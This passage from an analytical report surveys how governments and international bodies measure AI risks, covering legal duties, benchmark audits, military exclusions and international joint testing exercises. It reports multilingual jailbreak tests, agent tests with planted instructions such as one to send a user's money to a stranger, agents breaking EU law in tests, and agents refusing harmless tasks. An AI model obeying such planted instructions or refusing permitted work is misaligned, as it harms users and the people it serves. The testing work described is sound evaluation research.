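Several of these cells are open to dispute. The European duties on manipulation, cyberattack, weapons and loss of control come from Article 55 of the AI Act, which is binding, but those four risks are listed in the Code of Practice, which binds only its signatories. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, the Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to extend such a code to everyone. The cells are still marked "Duty" because a developer that never checked whether its model could help hackers would struggle to show that it complied with Article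 55.

The EU requires little disclosure of AI's environmental impact. Developers of general-purpose models must record each model's known or estimated energy use, and the AI Office can request the figure, but the public has no right to see it. Elsewhere, electricity companies know how much power a data centre draws, but not how much of it goes to AI rather than to other uses such as file storage.

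California's SB 53 accounts for three of the American cells. It covers many of the leading American developers, but only for their largest models and for catastrophic harms. New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but discrimination is still marked "Voluntary" because one city's law leaves out nearly all American applicants.

China's "Duty" for political manipulation is the most debatable entry. Testers check whether a chatbot's answers threaten the state or spread false information, but not whether it manipulates users in the state's favour. The duty on discrimination covers only what a chatbot writes.

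Japan's "Voluntary" entry for weapons and cyberattacks rests mainly on a question in official guidance about whether a system helps with crime. A Japanese company that follows the guidance would learn whether its chatbot refuses a dangerous request, but not how much an answer would have helped. The study of twenty middle powers found tests of how much a system helps, known as uplift testing, only in the European Code and a British description of how the AI Security Institute works. The bill outlined in November would change Japan's cyberattack entry from voluntary to mandatory.

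The British entry for emotional dependence reflects the institute's count of people who turn to AI for company or support. California's companion chatbot law is due to require operators to report how often they refer users to crisis services from July 2027, which would count emergencies rather than attachment. On concentration of power, the British competition authority has committed to monitoring partnerships between AI companies. American and Japanese competition officials have published studies of the AI market, but one-off studies do not count here.

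Seventeen cells record a duty, 16 a voluntary measurement and 17 nothing. Some of the empty cells match the framings. European law is strong where someone can claim a right, but weak on lawful job losses and on people who confide in chatbots every night. Washington has left the duties on severe risks to California. Seven of the ten British cells record voluntary measurements, which depend on developers cooperating or an institute choosing the subject. China tests whether chatbots threaten the state, but not whether the state endangers people. Under Japan's adoption framing, harm matters when it discourages people from using AI, and a tool's unfairness won't discourage an applicant who never learns of it.

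But 13 of the 17 empty cells are in the last three rows, where the framings hardly differ. No government in the table regularly measures how many jobs AI removes, however it frames AI. A simpler explanation for those rows is that nobody can trace the harm to one system on one day.

### What the audits counted

Researchers have tried to find such gaps systematically. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* lists every risk named in eight government policies from the EU, the United States and China and in 16 policies from nine AI developers. The researchers read the policies line by line, without using language models, and grouped similar risks, which gave 314 detailed risks in 45 broader categories.

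European and Chinese documents each covered 23 of the 45 risk categories. For the United States, the paper gives 20 in one place and 16 in another. It also says that all three share seven categories but lists ten, so its counts are only approximate. The gap between mentioning a risk and acting on it is a more reliable finding. Only seven of the 23 European categories came with mandatory requirements in the AI Act, and the rest appeared in explanatory passages or other provisions. Company policies together named more risks than the governments did, but mostly in lists of what customers must not do. DeepSeek and Baidu covered over 90% of the categories in China's rules on generative AI, and dealt with some other categories by telling users that they bore all the risk.

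The study is now mainly of historical interest because it predates the Code of Practice and the only American document it covered was the order that Trump revoked.

A later audit, *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), examined tests instead of rules. It checked which of 194,955 questions, drawn from six benchmarks that developers often cite publicly, test the abilities and tendencies that matter under Europe's Code. Experts first classified 597 questions by hand. The researchers then compared three language models with the experts and used the best one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify the rest. Its agreement with the experts was 0.75 for abilities and 0.82 for tendencies, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

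| What a question tests | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to make things up | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Doing AI research | 0 |

The three zeros are all central to loss of control, but they apply only to those six benchmarks, none of which was built to test hacking or autonomous agents. By then, the British institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory each had their own tests of self-replication. The paper is better evidence of what developers were showing the public in 2025 than of what anyone could test.

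*Bench-2-CoP* also reports that 88.2% of the questions bear on harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four systemic risks. This is misleading, because most of those questions are ordinary exam questions, which the researchers counted because a wrong answer could be an invention. The questions that directly test manipulation come to

642 ÷ 194,955 ≈ 0.3%

The bias figure is more reliable but narrow, because 96% of the questions come from one benchmark, BBQ. BBQ describes an ambiguous situation and checks whether the model fills in the missing facts with a stereotype. Public benchmarks had about 1,800 questions on bias for every question on hacking, whereas the government institutes gave hacking priority over bias.

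Even when a test exists, developers may not publish their results. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's yearly AI report, finds that almost all leading developers publish scores for ability, but few publish scores for responsible AI. Outsiders can sometimes run tests and publish the results themselves. Aithos, an Amsterdam firm, built a tool that gives AI agents realistic tasks in which they could break European law on data protection or AI. According to CX Today's *AI Models Flout EU Law in Up to 93% of Tested Scenarios*, all 12 models it tested broke the rules, the best in nearly half its runs and the worst in 93%. Since Aithos chose situations where the law could apply, those rates do not show how often the models break the law in everyday use.

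The August 2026 study of twenty middle powers, including the EU, Britain and Japan, counted legal provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Where a full search found nothing, the study recorded the absence as a finding. It collected 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals.

Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Of 136 provisions on testing, six were binding, and just two of those applied to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. Ninety of the 136 let organisations assess themselves. Most provisions that named a test did not define a passing result.

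Among the provisions on risk assessment, 21 covered fundamental rights, 21 covered cyberattacks, 11 covered loss of control, 11 covered weapons of mass destruction, and 5 covered concentration of power. Fewer than a quarter required sending the assessment to a named authority, so companies that follow the rules still keep much of what they learn to themselves. Eleven jurisdictions had an official body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office could act on its findings.

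The study is a working paper, and its categories come partly from the AI Act, which makes the EU's coverage look more complete than it might under another scheme. The number of provisions is a poor measure of their strength, since a single fine can matter more than a dozen recommendations. Like the two earlier audits, the study cannot show how many tests anyone ran.

### War and national security

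The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. According to its preamble, this is because national security is the member states' responsibility and international law is the better framework for the use of lethal force. If police later use a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies. SB 53 excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk.

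Researchers who look for gaps usually leave out military uses of AI. The World Internet Conference excludes them, though it calls them an important part of AI safety. The study of middle powers excluded them because governments often keep military rules secret, and a researcher cannot tell a secret rule from one that does not exist.

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began on 28 February 2026, showed what this exclusion can hide. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven, an AI-enabled system made by the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek described press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

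Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. If that is right, Anthropic had no way to count Claude's errors in the strike.

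Anthropic and the Pentagon were also in court over who controls how the military uses Claude. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use it for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and an appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September, The Next Web reported. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. Whoever wins, the case is about which uses are allowed and is unlikely to produce an error rate for the system.

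The one public number, more than 1,000 targets in a day, works out at

86,400 seconds ÷ 1,000 = about 86 seconds per target

This does not mean that anyone approved a target in 86 seconds, since many teams work at once and some had probably prepared targets long before. To judge Amodei's assurance about human decisions, outsiders would need to know how long reviewers spent on each target, how often they rejected one, and how old the images were. The armed forces may well hold these figures. The case for secrecy is strong during a war, because an enemy could learn what the system looks for. It is weaker for an overall error rate published a year later, because an enemy would learn very little from it about how to hide.

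### The state's own software

Governments measure their civilian use of AI more openly than their military use, with exceptions for the most sensitive uses. American federal agencies publish yearly lists of their AI uses, but the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to. The EU will have a public database of high-risk systems, but police, migration and border authorities will register theirs in a non-public section. Britain's public register of algorithmic tools has no common measure of performance.

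Japan uses its power as a customer. A 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires suppliers to complete check sheets and officials to verify a system before release and again after a major update. Public bodies must also report AI incidents, but to another part of the same government. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* concludes that such a chain produces a record without making anyone outside accountable.

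China's public registers cover services offered to the public, so they reveal little about software that officials use on citizens. The risk of concentrated power is greatest in this official use, because a government can use AI to watch and sort people on a scale that would once have required a huge number of clerks. Measuring market shares, as competition authorities do, would not detect that risk in any country.

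### Harms without a date

Incident reports cover specific events, so they can miss gradual effects. For example, an employer that decides not to hire a trainee doesn't have to notify a regulator within 15 days. The World Internet Conference puts effects on jobs, education and independent judgment in a separate group because they build up over years.

Research from the Bank of Korea, which the World Internet Conference cites, shows both the value and the difficulty of measuring AI's effect on employment. Between June 2022 and June 2026, employment among South Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of those jobs, or 94%. In the same industries, employment among people in their fifties rose. This pattern is consistent with AI replacing beginners while experienced staff stay on. But the bank says other changes in hiring also contributed and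 that it cannot isolate the effect of AI.

Experiments can detect harms that incident reports and surveys of AI use miss, if the question is narrow enough. The World Internet Conference describes one in which nearly 1,000 high school students practised mathematics, some of them with an AI tutor that could give answers directly. Those students did better while practising, but once they lost access to the tutor, they scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never used AI. No single lesson would have looked like an incident, and a survey would have recorded the same students as a success.

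Finding such harms requires measuring the same people repeatedly and comparing them with people who don't use AI. Officials therefore have to start collecting data before they know whether there is a problem. If they wait until nearly everyone uses AI, there may be nobody left to compare with.

### Undone science

Sociologists call research that is missing in this way "undone science". *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) uses the term for work that social movements or civil society groups think worth doing but that nobody funds or finishes. In one of its cases, people living beside refineries and chemical plants suspected that the emissions were making them ill. They had few official measurements that they trusted, so they took their own air samples with cheap devices called buckets. Regulators could discount the samples because a bucket captures only a few minutes of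 air, while official standards often rely on averages over much longer periods.

People harmed by AI are in a similar position. The British campaigners who wanted the benefits department's analysis of its fraud software did not have the records needed to check whether the software did harm, and neither did the applicants suing Workday. The organisations that had the records had little reason to check.

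An invented example illustrates the incentive. Suppose an audit of a hiring tool costs £40,000. The tool has a 10% chance of being seriously biased, and the audit would detect that bias 80% of the time. Fixing the bias would spare applicants £1 million in lost earnings. If it went undetected, there would be a 5% chance that applicants would sue and recover the money.

expected benefit to applicants: 0.10 × 0.80 × £1,000,000 = £80,000

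expected saving for the supplier: £80,000 × 0.05 = £4,000

The applicants together would gain twice what the audit costs, but the supplier would gain only a tenth of the cost, so a supplier that looks only at its own accounts will not pay for it. The applicants will not either, because they do not know one another and each has little to gain. Without a legal duty or public money, no one does the audit, the data are not collected, and rejected applicants earn less as a result.

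Public money also follows official priorities. Jackson and colleagues brought together 22 experts to list the unsolved problems in modelling AI risk, but covered only cyberattacks, weapons and parts of loss of control. They left out bias and job losses, while noting that some of the same questions might arise there. That is a reasonable limit for one workshop, but if most well-funded work has the same limit, methods for measuring bias and job losses will fall further behind, and officials will have a better excuse for not using them.

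The idea of undone science does not settle which research is missing. Campaigners against discrimination and people worried about censorship could both call their subject undone science, and a government with a limited budget would still have to choose which of them to fund.

### When a gap is a sound choice

Some things are not worth measuring. If the hiring tool in the example had a 2% chance of serious bias instead of 10%, the audit's expected benefit would fall to £16,000, well below its cost of £40,000. A law that required the same audit of every small firm's software would waste money that could pay for closer checks on tools used by millions. But someone has to know roughly how common serious bias is before deciding that audits are wasteful, and a few random audits would be a cheap way to estimate this.

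Measurement can also mislead. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues from the European Commission's research centre, observes that benchmarks shape the direction of AI development, and the Commission's summary of that work, *AI benchmarking* (2025), lists nine challenges. Once a score matters, developers have a reason to train for it. A company could teach its model to avoid the stereotypes in BBQ, advertise the result, and sell a hiring tool that still rejected older applicants. The buyer might have asked harder questions if there had been no score.

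False precision is the most serious problem in measuring the risk of rare disasters. In the 1970s, engineers began to estimate the risk of nuclear accidents by dividing an accident into steps and multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Jackson and colleagues explain that this method suits a reactor, whose failures engineers can list in advance, better than a general-purpose AI model used in open-ended ways.

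Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers try to use a model for a major cyberattack ten times a year, and that each attempt must pass three stages, with a 10% chance of success at each.

10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century

If each of the four inputs could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the result could plausibly be wrong by a factor of about

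3^√4 = 3² = 9

That gives a range from one attack in 11 years to one in 900. If all four errors pointed the same way, the estimate would be off by a factor of 3⁴, or 81. A minister who hears only "one a century" would not know how uncertain the estimate is. The calculation can still show at which stage a better defence would help most, but the exact figure should not be used to decide whether a model is safe to release.

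Measuring a risk can also do harm. To find ethnic bias, a company needs to know people's ethnicity. To measure emotional dependence properly, it might have to analyse its users' most private conversations. The usage-time figures that China collects from AI companion services are a less accurate measure of dependence, but also less intrusive.

These are good reasons for leaving particular things unmeasured, and a government that relies on them can say so. When British ministers announced that their institute would not work on bias, critics could ask who would. But the official British, American and Japanese documents that set testing priorities give no reason for leaving out job loss, so critics have no argument to check.

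## Whether shared tests and common reporting can fill the gaps

A government that leaves job loss out of its tests without giving a reason faces little pressure at home to explain itself. Pressure might come from abroad if countries had agreed on one list of risks and common ways to measure them. Supporters of a common list argue that it would keep any single framing from determining which risks count. Opponents expect governments to agree only on risks that embarrass none of them. They would rather keep different national systems, since Europe's rules may catch risks that American tests miss, and vice versa.

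The previous chapter's table of ten risks suggests that the contents of a shared list would depend heavily on how governments draw it up. All five jurisdictions have some official measurement of five risks: discrimination, privacy, political manipulation, cyberattacks and biological weapons. Nine of the ten risks have some official measurement in at least one jurisdiction. The list might therefore stop at five if every government had to agree to each risk, but it would reach nine, leaving out only job loss, if any government could add to it.

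### A network without "safety" in its name

Testing bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In its mission statement, the network (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* lists four priorities: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development. Under guidance, members planned to develop shared ways of interpreting test results so that they could respond consistently. This was the most ambitious priority because members would have to agree on which results were alarming.

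In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the Network's evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) highlights the dropped word. Britain, which became the Network's coordinator, and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes. The official reason does not explain why the Network also removed it, since fast progress is also a good reason to work on safety.

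China had not joined the Network as of July 2026. Members can test Chinese models, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3, but Chinese testers have no say in the Network's methods.

### The joint tests

| Exercise | Members taking part | What they tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (November 2024) | Led by the United States, Britain and Singapore | One model's mathematics, reading and general knowledge | Joint testing is possible, but methods need to match |
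| Second | All except the United States | Two models' answers on five harms, in ten languages | 85.1% and 73.7% of answers acceptable |
| Third (July 2025) | All except the United States | AI agents and fraud, data leaks and hacking | 46% and 23% of fraud and leak tasks passed |

The first exercise did little to test for harm. According to Korea AISI, the South Korean member, the testers ran three general benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

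In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) tested the open models Mistral Large and Gemma 2 with up to 699 prompts in each language. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and people judged whether each answer was acceptable. The models' safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak attempts. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in the other languages.

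The testers named the two models but did not say which one got which score. In some categories, the models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points. A hospital in Nairobi choosing between them could not tell from these results which one did better.

The exercise also showed how hard it is to apply one standard of harm everywhere. One prompt used T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* to test whether a model would help breach copyright. The Canadian team pointed out that the prompt was invalid in Canada, where copyright in Eliot's work expired on 1 January 2016, 50 years after the year of his death. The same help could still be unlawful in the EU, where copyright lasts 70 years after an author's death. The models also tended to avoid blunt refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, whose speakers may find them impolite. Testers who counted only explicit refusals, for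 instance to apply a pass mark like China's, could misjudge those answers.

The third exercise tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the part on fraud and data leaks, in which testers gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as creating a fake identity. Others were harmless but included a planted instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. On average, the better model handled 46% of tasks acceptably and the other handled 23%.

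These rates do not mean that the agents did harm in all the other cases. Refusing a harmless task counted as a failure, and so did some technical breakdowns. The sample was also small. For a pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 156) ≈ 0.08, or 8 percentage points

The test is therefore precise enough to distinguish the two models, but not to rank languages whose scores differ by a few points. Two other AI models also marked the work. They disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the marking model and the language. One task asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the AI markers classified it as harmless. Governments could not safely compare scores marked this way unless people checked a good share of them.

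### Agreement on method

In early 2026 the Network published its first list of points on which members agree. UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* gives eight:

- decide what an evaluation is for before designing it
- be open about methods so that others can repeat the test
- match the test conditions to the purpose, such as measuring a model's best performance or its everyday use
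- check the quality of the test and its results
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- show uncertainty and use realistic conditions
- consider different languages and cultures

None of the eight names a risk. The members also left open whether evaluators should use a "risk model", meaning an explanation of how the thing measured could lead to real harm. Guidance followed in July 2026, when the Network met in Seoul. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance tells outside evaluators how to set objectives, choose benchmarks, draw out a model's abilities and keep records. A team testing hiring software and a team testing hacking skill could both follow it exactly, so it doesn't determine which risks evaluators measure.

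This looks like the narrowing that opponents of a common list predict. In November 2024 the members planned to interpret results together, and by 2026 they were agreeing on how to report them. The timing also fits a dispute over the problem. The United States helped lead the first exercise under the Biden administration and was missing from the next two. It later published the key practices itself, after the Network had dropped "safety" from its name. But the public statements don't mention a dispute, and problems with translation and automatic marking were a good reason to work on methods first.

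Bias was also a possible topic for the third exercise, according to Korea AISI. Seah and colleagues say they chose fraud and data leaks after reviewing research on agents and the risks already seen in real use. That is a reasonable basis, though it favours harms that researchers already study.

Countries that want to test for bias can do so together. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes a challenge run by a Singaporean government agency. More than 350 people in nine Asian countries looked for stereotypes in regional languages and got models to produce over 1,000 of them.

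### One form for AI incidents

A common incident form would avoid some of the Network's difficulties, because governments would not have to run the same test. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) propose one for the OECD and argue that governments should agree on it before building their own systems, since aligning those systems later would be costly.

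The OECD's definition of an incident is broader than those in the laws compared earlier. It covers the development of AI as well as its use, and the harms it covers include injury, property damage, disruption of critical infrastructure, environmental harm and breaches of human or labour rights. The attack on Hugging Face would therefore qualify as an incident, or at least as a hazard, even though OpenAI was still testing its agents. Age discrimination by hiring software would qualify too.

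To design the form, Perset and colleagues gathered 88 possible criteria from four existing sources, including the AI Incident Database and an OECD portal on product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three sources, which they call the "minimum common denominator", and then added 19 that they considered important. This suggests that a common list can include more than what everyone already accepts. However, governments approved the form in December 2024, a month before Trump returned to office, so they might not agree on the same list today.

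Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's part in the event, details of the person reporting, supporting material, the severity of the harm and the type of harm. A report can be complete without the date, the country, the system's name or its developer. If applicants in Lisbon and Tokyo reported the same hiring tool without naming it or its developer, officials might never connect the two cases. The form also has no field for how many decisions the system had made, so nobody could calculate how often it went wrong.

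The OECD's form does not require anyone to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) treats a reporting system's policy goal and who submits reports as separate design choices, and the OECD leaves both to governments. National deadlines, which run from one hour to 15 days, would not change. Perset and colleagues see some value in this variety because differences between countries' reports would show how each country perceives an incident.

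### Sixty reports from 44 organisations

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, when it chaired the G7 group of advanced economies. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, and since February 2025 organisations have been able to report on how they follow the code's 11 actions. The OECD (2026) launched a simpler version of the reporting form in May, aimed especially at small and medium-sized firms.

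By 19 November 2026, the OECD list contained 60 reports from 44 organisations in 11 countries. Sixteen organisations had reported twice. Japan has 11 of the organisations, France 10, the United States 9, Canada 5, and Germany and South Korea 2 each. Denmark, India, Israel, Luxembourg and Romania have one each. No organisation from China or Britain has reported. By comparison, CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* counts 66 countries in the group of governments that support the process.

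Participation seems to depend on who is promoting it. No French report appeared in 2025, and all ten French reports came after France, as chair of the G7, hosted the launch of the new form. Pledges are a less reliable sign of participation. Mistral pledged a report in May but had not published one by 19 November. Amazon and SoftBank, which both reported in 2025, had also pledged new reports that had not appeared by then.

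The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* asks all participants, from OpenAI to a South Korean school, about their practices and policies, including risk assessment and incident reporting. A company can therefore explain how it handles incidents without saying how many it had, and describe its tests without giving the scores. The OECD publishes the reports without checking them. They may help a small firm copy a good procedure from a larger one, but they cannot show which firm's products are safer.

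### The two expert panels

Two international panels review research on AI risks, including some that national testers leave out. Neither runs its own tests or can demand a company's records.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable models, whereas the 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. Bengio, the chair, writes that the team narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, partly to complement a new United Nations panel. The British AI Security Institute, whose own remit excludes bias, helps run the report's secretariat, but there is no evidence that this influenced the choice. The 2026 report still has chapters on jobs and human autonomy, which most national testing bodies neglect.

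The 40-member United Nations panel has taken on much of the rest. Its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers human rights, child safety, the environment and the economy as well as security. It links chatbots that reinforce users' existing beliefs to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. It concludes that the many existing rules and guidelines on AI ethics and rights "rarely measure real-world effectiveness". The full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

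Both panels can draw attention to a neglected risk, but they depend on evidence that others have collected. If no country counts the people who become dependent on a chatbot, a panel can describe the known deaths but cannot say how common dependence is.

Membership also divides the international bodies, as the table shows.

| Body | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| International Network | Member | Not a member |
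| Hiroshima reports | 9 organisations | None |
| Advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report | No government nominee | Government nominee |
| United Nations panel | 2 experts | 2 experts |

The United States backed the first International AI Safety Report but declined to back the second. Only the United Nations panel includes people from both countries, and they serve in a personal capacity, so they can agree on evidence without committing their governments. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai praises the panel for reaching a high degree of consensus quickly and treats its report as a template for further dialogue.

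### When evidence crosses borders

In a few cases, one country's evidence changed what another did. The clearest example is China's rules on AI companions, which grew partly out of a teenager's death in Florida. That death has not led to a similar federal duty in the United States. This supports the idea that national systems can cover each other's gaps, although the evidence came from a public tragedy and not from an official test.

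Testing methods spread more easily than results. American testers use Britain's Inspect software, and the Network's July guidance builds on an American document. The Frontier Model Forum's July brief on multilingual testing for weapons and cyber risks cites the Network's multilingual exercise. Cases in which a foreign test score made a developer fix a fault are harder to find. The third exercise could hardly have prompted a fix, because the testers did not name the models.

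Hiring software will provide a better test from December 2027, when European suppliers must start to examine their data for bias. Researchers could choose tools sold in both Europe and Japan, record each fault that suppliers correct for European customers, and check a year later whether Japanese customers have received the same correction. If most have not, the belief that national systems fill each other's gaps would be wrong for discrimination. It is already wrong for job loss, because no country in the comparison regularly measures it.

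The case for a common list would fail if governments measured only what the list required. Researchers could record what each country measured before it adopted the OECD form and again three years later. If those countries dropped measurements that the form does not require, and countries outside the scheme kept theirs, the common form would probably have widened the gaps. Another warning sign would be a country that adopted the form and reported no human rights breaches while its courts were still hearing cases like the one against Workday.
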